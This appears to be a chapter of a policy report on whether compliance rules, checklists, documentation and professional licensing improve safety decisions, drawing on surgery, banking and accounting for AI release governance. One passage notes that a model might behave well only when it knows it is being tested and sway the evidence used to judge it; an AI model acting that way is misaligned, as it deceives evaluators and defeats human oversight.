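A compliance framework usually sets minimums, such as a number of tests or hours of review, rather than charging fines. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a game to study how people respond to an imposed minimum. An agent, who played the worker, had 120 units of money and could give some to a principal, who played the employer. The principal received two units for every unit the agent gave. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a minimum transfer or leave the choice open. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum.

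Whether control benefits the principal depends on who the agents are. In an invented example, seven of ten agents would freely give 30 units each and the other three would give nothing, for a total of 210. If the principal requires at least 10 from each, the three selfish agents now give 30 between them. If the generous seven resent the requirement and cut their gifts to 20 each, the total falls to 170. But if they cut them only to 27, the total rises to 219, and the requirement is worth having even though they resent it.

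Later experiments mostly resemble the milder case. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) tried to replicate one version of the game without success. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated two versions four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum.

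They also ran the game with hypothetical choices, paying 228 people a flat amount whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. Metcalf and colleagues found the opposite discrepancy, as real parents showed a reaction that their hypothetical parents did not. People seem to predict poorly how they will react to control. An AI company would therefore learn less than it hoped from asking its staff whether compliance rules were undermining their judgment.

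Many people on an evaluation team may be like the seven generous agents, who would have worked hard without a rule. If a policy has them use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, as Anthropic's once did, some who would otherwise have used 3% may stop at 1%. They might do so because they resent the rule, or because they take the number as expert advice about how much is enough. The rule would still help with a team that would otherwise have used almost none.

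*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review chapter, argues that punishing people who don't cooperate undermines trust in everyone else's motives. For example, a reviewer who sees a colleague file a careful report may wonder whether the colleague was careful only because of the audit.

All these experiments measured how much people gave, cooperated or misrepresented, not how well they judged difficult cases. They support the part of the displacement claim that concerns effort and motive, but do not show whether working under detailed rules makes evaluators worse at noticing what the rules omit.

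### The surgical checklist

The main purpose of a checklist is to stop people from forgetting things. It normally carries no penalty and doesn't specify how much effort to make. The best known is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items that a team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items are simple facts, such as whether the patient has a known allergy or whether the nurse has counted the sponges. Others require discussion. Everyone introduces themselves by name and role, the surgeon reviews critical and unexpected steps, and at the end the team discusses its main concerns for the patient's recovery.

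Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in rural Tanzania, following 3,733 patients before it was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The results were so good that governments and hospitals around the world quickly adopted it. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) to study it across the province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared 109,341 operations in the three-month periods before adoption with 106,370 in the periods after it.

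| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pilot hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Four pilot hospitals in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Four pilot hospitals in poorer countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

In the pilot hospitals, all the declines were statistically significant except the decline in deaths at the richer sites (p = 0.18). Neither of the Ontario declines was statistically significant.

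The pilot study had no comparison group, and the hospitals received more than a checklist. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the investigators told each team where its existing practice was deficient. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching, although Haynes and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for whether an observer was in the room.

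Part of the improvement came from teams completing steps they had been skipping. The researchers tracked six basic measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. Patients received all six in 34.2% of operations before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, so teams using it still missed at least one in more than two out of five operations. Some of the benefit may have come from conversation instead. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, and all had to introduce them with the checklist. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams conducted the briefings, so nobody knows how much of the fall in complications came from completing steps such as giving antibiotics and how much from talking.

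*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent effects on patients. Most of the research has designs as weak as the first study's. None of the 13 studies in another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, assigned the checklist at random. In a stronger trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. A checklist can therefore make surgery considerably safer, but it is unclear why it apparently did so little in Ontario.

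### Why Ontario got so little from it

Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that sent the researchers copies of their checklists, 79 used a Canadian version, 9 had written their own and 4 used the WHO's. The effect did not vary much across these versions, so Ontario's checklists were not obviously worse than the WHO's.

Ontario's patients had less to gain, since 61% of the operations did not involve a hospital stay and few patients died even before the checklist was introduced. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out the halving seen in the pilot study but not a smaller, useful benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370), which most people would consider worth a two-minute conversation.

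The difference in complications is harder to explain. They fell by almost a third in the richer pilot hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, while trained collectors followed the pilot patients, so the Ontario figures may have missed some complications. But if the records missed the same share before and after the checklist was introduced, they would still have shown a fall of a third if one had occurred.

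The pilot hospitals may have cared about their checklist, while Ontario's hospitals were obeying an order. Urbach and colleagues tried to test this by comparing early and late adopters, assuming that early adopters were more enthusiastic, and found no substantial difference. But adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, because a hospital manager may adopt a checklist early without any surgeon wanting it. Lack of training does not easily explain Ontario's results either, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special intervention or educational programme when they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies with effects as large as the WHO's had included team training or a wider safety system. The educational programmes in Ontario could have ranged from training of that kind to an emailed document.

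The compliance rate is the most suspicious figure in the Ontario study. Hospitals reported how often they used the checklist, and typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed it. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

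Direct observation supports his doubts. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. The teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 checks. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* also found that compliance fell short, and that it varied between surgical specialties. Neither study covered Ontario, but the Levy study shows that a hospital can report perfect compliance while its teams skip most of the checks.

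If Ontario's teams did the same, the study shows little about what happens when surgeons use a checklist properly. It does show what happened when a government required hospitals to report using one, which is closer to what AI regulators can do. The Ontario figures suggest that such a requirement may achieve little by itself.

### A list and a power to stop

In one of the most famous successes of a medical checklist, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) used five steps to reduce catheter infections in Michigan intensive care units. Catheters are thin tubes that doctors put into patients' large veins to deliver drugs, and bacteria that get in along the tube can kill. Doctors were to wash their hands, wear full sterile clothing and cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed. In 103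 units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

The doctors already knew all five steps on the list. Several other things changed when it was introduced. Hospitals put the equipment in one cart, so nobody had to search for a drape. Each unit regularly received its own infection rate. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

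In *Reality check for checklists* (2009), the sociologist Charles Bosk, Mary Dixon-Woods, Christine Goeschel and Pronovost himself argued that a list is a technical tool, while the main obstacles to safer care were social, such as a nurse's difficulty in correcting a senior doctor. They were objecting to the account, common among journalists and policymakers, that a simple list had saved lives. *Explaining Michigan* (2011), a longer analysis by Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, added that the programme persuaded staff to see infections as a problem they could solve rather than a normal hazard of intensive care, and that units could see others doing better. This explanation is plausible and comes partly from people who ran the programme, but they developed it afterwards, and no trial compared units given the list alone with units given both the list and the nurses' new authority.

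England then tried to reproduce the result in a programme called Matching Michigan. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter days, but infections were also falling in units that had not yet joined. English hospitals were already under pressure to reduce infections, so it is unclear how much the programme contributed to the fall. The Michigan study had no comparison group, so some of its improvement could have a similar cause.

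An AI company could easily copy the power to stop by letting an evaluator halt a release meeting if, for example, nobody had tried to break the latest version of a safeguard. She could point to the checklist if senior colleagues objected. She could also add reasons to stop, but could not waive those already on the list.

An AI safety team would find the regular infection figures harder to copy, because it has no monthly figure for the risk of a catastrophe. It may end up counting completed forms instead.

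### Checklists and documentation for AI

Most research on lists and forms for AI developers concerns fairness, such as whether a hiring system wrongly ranks women below men. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Michael Madaio, Luke Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a checklist with 48 practitioners. Its items followed the stages of a product from first idea to launch and beyond.

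The practitioners said that fairness work often depended on individuals who cared about it and raised it on their own initiative. They thought a checklist could make this work a normal part of the job and give those individuals some backing, much as the Michigan checklist did for nurses. They also worried that colleagues would treat it as a formality, and that it would be a burden if it didn't fit their existing work. Madaio and colleagues did not test whether teams with the checklist built fairer products. Their study shows what practitioners expected to help, and they were likely to think well of a checklist they had spent hours designing.

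Karen Boyd (2021) ran something closer to an experiment, in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. A datasheet describes how people collected a dataset, what it contains, and what it is suitable for. Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning task and a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Eleven also had a datasheet. They used it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve.

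This is direct but small-scale evidence that paperwork can prompt thought. An important limit is that the engineers were reading a datasheet that somebody else had written well. At a company, someone has to fill in the datasheet first, possibly just before a deadline, and Boyd did not study how that affects the writer's judgment. Thinking aloud for a researcher also encourages people to voice concerns they might keep to themselves at work, and people who notice a problem still have to deal with it.

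Agathe Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked whether fairness toolkits produce "a checkbox culture". These toolkits are software that measures fairness, such as whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, and may offer ways to correct the difference. The researchers asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to develop a model and compared work done with and without toolkits. They found that a toolkit could bring up problems that someone had not considered, but could also narrow attention to the harms it was able to measure. The practitioners' backgrounds and organisations strongly influenced which effect occurred.

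Dangerous-capability tests could narrow attention in the same way. A release committee that sees scores for biology, cyberattack and automated research may spend its meeting on those three subjects. If the main danger is that the model behaves well only when it knows it is being tested, the committee will not discover this by studying the scores more closely. Unlike a biased hiring system, such a model may also affect the evidence used to judge it, so findings about fairness tools probably understate the problem.

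### Items that require an answer

No study has varied the features of a single checklist one at a time, so any advice about design depends on comparing studies that differ in many ways. The features with the most support are going through the list as a team, letting a junior member stop the work, and making sure people later learn how things turned out. The Michigan programme had all three. Local adaptation has weaker support. The pilot hospitals adjusted the surgical checklist to their own routines, but so did some hospitals in Ontario.

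The wording of an item probably matters too. A nurse can answer "Has the patient received antibiotics?" with one word, which is enough because the only danger is that somebody forgot. "Did the testers use the final version of the model?" is a good item of this kind for an AI release. "Are the safeguards adequate?" is a poor one because answering it properly takes weeks of work, and a ticked box doesn't show whether anyone did that work.

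The surgical checklist requires the surgeon to say what unexpected steps there might be, instead of confirming that there are none. A release committee could likewise have each evaluator name the most important thing the tests might have missed and what result would have changed her recommendation. To answer, she would have to think about this particular model, at least the first time. By the tenth release she may have a stock answer, so the committee would need to change the questions now and then or ask a different person.

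Checklists of open questions are hard to audit because an auditor can count ticks much more easily than she can judge a conversation. If a regulator or a board wants a percentage, staff have a reason to replace the open questions with ones that produce a percentage. Ontario's hospitals could report 99% compliance because they had to report only whether the checklist was completed. To find out whether an AI company's reviewers use their checklist to think, an auditor would have to sit in on some of their meetings, as Levy and colleagues did in operating rooms, and count how many of the questions anyone discusses.

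## Licensing AI engineers and the record of licensing elsewhere

Nurses in the Michigan infection programme could stop a doctor because their hospitals let them, and the hospitals could have withdrawn that permission. An engineer's licence comes from the state rather than her employer. If her employer tells her to approve an unsafe bridge, she can reply that she might lose her licence and be unable to practise at any other firm. Some lawyers and AI researchers want people who build AI to have the same protection and face the same risk of losing a licence. Nobody has tried this with AI engineers, so the evidence has to come from other licensed occupations and from earlier attempts to license people who write software.

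### What Sharma proposes

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma sets out the most detailed licensing plan in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her opening example is the rush of AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020, when one developer built, tested and deployed a system within four weeks. A review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Under her plan, selling a hospital a tool with basic errors like those in the Covid-19 models would be malpractice, and the engineer could lose the right to practise.

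Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a federal board. University researchers and open-source contributors would not, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Sharma leaves the exact boundary to the board. She is confident that training a model should count as AI engineering, but leaves open whether testing a model or compiling its training data should.

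That boundary affects which safety decisions would require a licence. If testing falls outside it, the evaluators who decide how hard to probe a model for dangerous abilities would need no licence. The exemption for research could also cover much of what a frontier company does before it has a product to sell, including the decision to continue a risky training run.

To qualify, engineers would take a degree with a fairly standard curriculum and then show the board that they are competent. Sharma says very few AI degrees make courses in safety, security or ethics compulsory, and she would require them. Half of the board's members would come from outside the profession.

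The board and professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards. Sharma would have them follow the process behind the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing drafts in practice and inviting public criticism. If work on AI standards had begun when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and taken as long, the standards would appear in 2026 and cover a kind of model that hardly anyone still uses. Sharma expects engineers to keep revising their standards, and they could probably do so faster than a legislature. But standards as meticulous as she wants would also go out of date soonest.

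The standards would matter in court. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done and may ignore usual industry practice. For professionals, the jury decides only whether the defendant fell below the profession's accepted practice, a test called customary care. Sharma argues that courts will not apply this test to AI engineers until the engineers have licences and binding standards. Under customary care, people could sue a careless engineer even if they had no contract with her, but an engineer who followed accepted practice would have a good defence even if the outcome was terrible.

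When a large team builds a product, it is hard to say who is responsible for malpractice. Sharma's answer draws on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. Engineers had approved a design change without checking it properly, each relying on somebody else. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it, and Missouri revoked two engineers' licences. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the data to the adversarial testing. At Anthropic, that would presumably mean the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would then need licences or a licensed engineer willing to sign.

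Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal. It could censure or fine her, require retraining, limit the type of work she may do, or revoke her licence. The tribunal would be useful even where nobody can sue, for example because victims can't prove what caused their losses.

Sharma thinks licensing would benefit engineers too. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would force her to treat them negligently. Similarly, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers publish them. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to ask for anything reckless. Since a licence belongs to the engineer, she could take it to a competitor or use it to reassure investors in her own company.

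### The engineer who refuses alone

*The social dilemma in AI development*, a short paper by Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), had already made the case for protecting objectors. It describes a developer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting this would make the product perform worse. She tells her managers, who may ignore her or threaten to replace her. Society would be better off if every developer refused such work, but a developer who refuses alone loses her job and changes nothing, because someone else finishes the product.

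Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with national registers of developers and the loss of the licence for unethical work. They expect that a developer who refuses unethical work would then be unlikely to be replaced, because every possible replacement would follow the same code. They also expect companies to benefit, because a company that can't find anyone to do unethical work would no longer have to worry about a competitor that can.

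This describes the problem well, but the remedy works only if almost every engineer can be relied on to refuse. Suppose a company can ask ten licensed engineers in turn to approve a release, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the company gets its approval about two times in three. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse rises to about 90%. Real engineers would not decide independently. They are likely to refuse together if the rule is clear, but if it is vague, at least one is likely to disagree with the rest in good faith.

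Sharma's standard of care makes the vague cases harder. She points out that a minority opinion is not malpractice if a responsible school of thought supports it. She counts this as an advantage because it leaves room for experiment, but it also protects the engineer who approves a release. Two licensed engineers might disagree, both for respectable reasons, about whether a safeguard against bioweapons misuse is strong enough. The one who refuses to approve the release could not tell her employer that approval would be malpractice, so the employer would ask the other engineer to approve it.

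A licence best supports an engineer's refusal when the profession has already agreed on the answer, as it might about releasing a powerful model without any testing. It helps much less with judgment calls, which make up most of the difficult safety decisions at frontier companies. Preventing obvious abuses would still have some value, though companies already hesitate to ask engineers for those.

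### An oath without a licence

Others would start with an oath. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, published a version of the Hippocratic Oath for AI practitioners in 2018. The surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) drafted another in a TIME article, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, after watching her son take his oath as a medical student. She named it after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI systems could escape human control. Engineers would promise, among other things, to attribute their training data, to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risk, and to build nothing that people cannot oversee, control or reverse.

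Suskind offers the oath as a starting point for people who know the field better, and it needs their revisions. A model can't be recalled once others have copied its published weights, so a promise to build nothing irreversible would seem to forbid all open-weight releases. Many AI engineers would refuse to swear that. Another clause forbids systems designed to deceive, which safety researchers would violate when they train a model to deceive, as they sometimes do to find out whether their tests can detect it.

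An oath without a register or tribunal to back it depends on conscience and on colleagues who remember it. Many of the Dutch bankers still pushed the loan, although a disciplinary body backed their oath. A new oath would at least cost little, but a company might cite it when a regulator asks what the company has done about safety.

### How far AI resembles medicine

Both the licence and the oath borrow from medicine. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient first. AI developers have no patient and work for companies with duties to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, many of which it revised after failures such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis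 untreated. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies for turning principles into practice. Doctors also answer to boards and courts that can punish them.

Sharma can fairly reply that a licence is meant to supply two of the four. Medical boards also had to be created, and American medicine in the 1800s, which she describes as having barely trained doctors and a flood of lawsuits, sounds less like a profession than AI engineering does now. Mittelstadt might not object, since he was criticising the belief that published principles are enough, and he himself suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

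His point about aims is harder to answer. A doctor who harms a patient usually learns of it, while the people an AI system harms may be strangers in another country whose losses the developer never hears about. A statute can declare that engineers owe a duty to the public, but it can't bring them into contact with the people their work affects. Civil engineers are a better comparison because the people who will drive over their bridges are strangers too, and civil engineers have had licences in the United States for about a century.

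### Whether there is a standard to enforce

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks how courts should treat people who build AI, and his answer differs from the one Sharma attributes to him. He thinks the customary-care test suits occupations in which the work depends on subjective judgment, bad outcomes are hard to avoid, and society needs the service. He thinks conventional software development meets these conditions but is unsure whether AI development does.

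For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, which makes the builder pay for harm however careful she was. Strict liability discourages people from offering a service, which would be a serious problem in medicine, but he thought society could still manage with less AI. Later, courts could apply a customary care standard to the parts of the work where experts still disagree, and ordinary negligence to the parts where they agree. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend one another's work, also prefers strict liability for now.

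Sharma describes Choi as doubtful because the field is young and has no consensus. She replies that these are reasons to professionalise, since a licensing board would force engineers to work out standards. She adds that no profession has complete standards and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. This is a reasonable answer to the common objection that there is nothing yet to enforce, but it misses part of what Choi wrote. He says there is little agreement about AI developers' duties, but he treats disagreement as a reason to defer to a profession. One of his doubts is that modern AI methods may lead experts to agree, in which case a jury could apply their shared standard without special deference. The other is that society did not yet depend on AI, a claim that has become weaker since 2024.

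Strict liability has its own problem, because no company, let alone an individual engineer, could pay for a catastrophe. Sharma expects an insurance market to develop, but insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and no such record exists for catastrophic AI releases.

Doctors may be losing the legal protection that Sharma wants engineers to have. The American Law Institute is an association of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law often influence courts. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), it revised its standard for medical negligence in 2024 to rely less on customary practice and more on what care is reasonable. If courts adopt the new standard, a doctor who did what most doctors do could still lose a malpractice suit. Under the same rule, AI engineers would have less protection, but also less reason to rely on a common industry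 practice that everyone knows is poor.

### Feasibility and self-interest

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) discussed an early version of Sharma's article. He saw the appeal of the idea but wrote, without elaborating, that it "never seemed feasible". One obvious difficulty is deciding who counts as an AI engineer, because the people who train models come from physics, statistics and linguistics, and some have no degree.

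Barrister Jacob Turner and AI policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggested a way round this in the Law Gazette in late 2023. British financial regulation covers people by what they do rather than by job title or qualification, and a law could likewise cover any individual who develops AI systems in the course of business. That definition would include a supermarket analyst who predicts demand for strawberries. A law covering only people who train, test or release the most capable models would apply to perhaps a few thousand people at a handful of companies, which seems manageable. But the profession would be so small that members of a disciplinary tribunal would often know the accused or hope to work for her employer.

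The standard economic objection to licensing is that professions use it to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes much of this. Cosmetologists in the United States need on average about ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a difference that is hard to justify on safety grounds. She also admits that medical boards lack money and staff and punish too little. To guard against these problems, she proposes putting outsiders on the board, funding it properly, and having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against North Carolina's dental board, which made boards run by practitioners subject to antitrust law unless the state actively supervises them.

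Protectionism would probably take another form in AI. The largest companies employ many of the people with the expertise to write the standards, and they can afford whatever training a board demands, while smaller competitors may not be able to. Sharma similarly thinks that licensing companies or models would favour the dominant firms. Licensing individuals might not avoid the problem if most of them work for those firms.

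### What a licence certifies when AI writes the code

Lovén (2026) raises a newer objection in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, arguing that licences exist because competent judgment was scarce and customers could not recognise it. AI now produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost, so a licensed lawyer may sign a contract review that a model drafted, and the client can no longer tell from the licence where the substance came from. Lovén writes about professions generally and offers no data, but AI engineering may be the clearest example. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

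An examination in writing training code would therefore test a skill that Anthropic's engineers now use for less than a fifth of their code. That figure is only a rough guide to how much of the judgment is theirs, because a person may still decide what to build and whether to accept the result. But for every line an engineer wrote, she would be answering for more than four that she did not write. The public can learn very little from her signature if nobody has time to read those lines properly.

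Lovén suggests narrower credentials instead. One would certify people to use AI for a specific kind of task, as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. A third would certify the way of working rather than the worker. The strict-liability credential resembles the engineer's seal in Sharma's plan. It fits safety decisions fairly well, because the important questions there are who approved the release and on what evidence. An examination for it would have to ask candidates to find the flaw in an evaluation report that looks convincing, quite possibly one that a model wrote.

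### Whether licences raise quality

Sharma argues from the history of medicine, which improved after it professionalised. But the same decades brought antiseptic surgery and bacteriology, so the history can't show how much licensing contributed. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of licensing by comparing places or periods with different rules.

Studies of licensing in other occupations have mostly found discouraging results. A 2015 White House review reported that stricter requirements were associated with better quality in only two of twelve studies, while prices usually rose. In a well-known paper, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the dental records of Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more.

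John Barrios (2022) studied certified public accountants, whose profession Sharma holds up as a model. At different times, American states raised the education requirement for these accountants to 150 credit hours, which added roughly a fifth year of university. Fewer people entered the profession after the change, and the states lost strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the tougher rule were no better than the others by the measures Barrios had, such as how their careers went.

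The licensing of midwives is the main exception. In the early twentieth century, American states and cities began to require licences for midwives, many of whom had no formal training. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared places that introduced the requirement at different times between 1900 and 1940 and found that it reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

These results can be reconciled because the studies make different comparisons. The dental and accounting studies compare strict licences with slightly less strict ones, in occupations where everybody already had years of training, while the midwifery study compares a licence with none. AI engineers have no licence, so in that respect they resemble the midwives. But a frontier company already chooses its staff from a large number of very capable applicants, and a minimum standard would exclude few of them. Any gain from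 licensing would have to come from teaching engineers something they don't currently learn, such as how to test for dangerous abilities, or from making them answerable for what they approve. The studies of training requirements hardly address accountability.

### Predicting who will behave badly

A licensing board also judges character, and some evidence suggests that early behaviour helps predict later misconduct. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had later disciplined, and compared them with 469 classmates who had clean records. Their student files contained signs of unprofessional behaviour for 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of later discipline were three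 times as high for students with such a record. Severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to turn up or to follow up on patients, was the strongest predictor. Low grades and test scores were much weaker predictors.

A bad file is only weak evidence that a student will later be disciplined. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 2% of graduates. Among 1,000 students, 20 will be disciplined, and about 8 of them will have a bad file. So will about 186 of the 980 who are never disciplined. A school that expelled everyone with a bad file would lose 194 students to stop 8, and would still miss the other 12.

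| Of 1,000 students | Bad file | Clean file |
|---|---|---|
| Later disciplined | 8 | 12 |
| Never disciplined | 186 | 794 |

A better use of the finding is to give those students closer supervision, which does much less harm than expulsion if the prediction is wrong. An AI company could do the same with an evaluator who keeps leaving tests unfinished. Papadakis and colleagues did not test whether supervision or teaching would have changed anybody's later conduct. Many medical board cases involve drugs, alcohol, sexual misconduct or fraud, and boards do not mainly punish subtle errors of judgment, so their cases offer little parallel to a reckless but polite decision to release a model.

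### Software engineers have been here before

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) came out against licensing. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about building reliable software for a licence to guarantee it, so licensing would falsely assure the public of engineers' competence. It also thought that an examination designed around traditional engineering would exclude many of the best programmers. The other large society, the IEEE Computer Society, was more sympathetic, and the two stopped working together on licensing.

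The national council that writes engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013. It offered the examination five times, attracted 81 candidates in total, and dropped it after April 2019.

So few people came mainly because they didn't need to. American states generally require a licence from engineers who offer their services directly to the public, and many exempt those who work on their own employer's products. Under this industrial exemption, a bridge designer needs a licence but a car or database designer usually does not. An AI licence that followed the usual pattern would exempt almost everybody at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters would have to persuade legislators to omit the exemption, against the wishes of some very rich companies.

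Canada protects the title of engineer more strictly, and in Alberta this led to a lawsuit. The province's engineering regulator asked a court to stop Jobber, a software company in Edmonton, from calling its unlicensed staff software engineers. Technology executives complained that the rule made it harder to recruit, since the title is normal everywhere else. In November 2023 the judge sided with Jobber, finding no evidence that the titles put the public at risk. At about the same time, the provincial government changed the law to let software workers use the title without a licence.

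Restricting who may use a title is much weaker than restricting who may do the work, and Alberta gave up even the title restriction once employers objected. The ACM's argument about immature knowledge is more than 25 years old and largely out of date for software in aircraft or pacemakers. It applies rather well to frontier AI, where developers disagree about what would count as adequate evidence that a model is safe. Sharma would say that software has no profession because people waited for agreement, and she may be right about that too.

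### Senior bankers and personal responsibility

Britain took a different approach with its bankers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", claiming either that they had not known what was happening or that everyone had decided together. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, requires a regulator's approval before anyone takes certain senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can punish her personally if the bank breaks a rule in her area and they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

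A computer migration at the bank TSB involved a decision similar to releasing an AI model. In April 2018, TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over a weekend, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had enough evidence that its main supplier, which depended on many subcontractors, was ready. An AI executive who approved a release based on a colleague's assurance that the safeguards worked would be in a similar position.

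Cases like this are rare, and the penalties can be modest. Regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint, and he kept his job. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, around 95% of firms said the regime was improving behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and no study compares them with British banks outside the regime. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome.

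Still, it avoids several problems that make an engineer's licence difficult. It needs no agreed curriculum or definition of an AI engineer, and it covers the chief executive. Frontier companies have already named some of the people who approve releases, so a legislature could begin with them. The fines in California's SB 53 fall on the company and may matter little to the executive who made the decision. A personal penalty would matter more to her, but it would also encourage her to collect paperwork showing that she took reasonable steps, so Power's warning about work organised around the audit applies fully to her.

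Governments license some individuals for safety-critical technical work, such as nuclear reactor operators. In frontier AI, the closest steps toward such licensing concern people who check the work of others.

### Starting with the auditors

In September 2025 the British government published a *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system does what its developer claims. An earlier government study had counted 524 firms offering it in the United Kingdom, and buyers have no good way to tell which of them are competent. The government planned to work with professional bodies and other organisations to start building a profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs. Formal certification would come later. Older professions developed in roughly the same order. The government also set aside £11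 million for research on better assurance methods. The plan does not prevent unqualified people from selling audits.

California's AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would go further in one respect by making people who carry out AI audits required by state law enrol with a state agency. Anyone could report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The Assembly passed the bill, but it did not become law in 2025. Enrolment would mainly give the state a list of auditors and a way to receive complaints. It is much less than a licence, since auditors would not have to pass an examination.

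Auditors are a sensible group to license first. They work for outside clients, so the industrial exemption that left the software examination with few candidates would not normally apply to them. There are also fewer auditors than engineers. AI companies might even welcome licensing, since a clean report from a recognised auditor is worth more than one from an unknown auditor.

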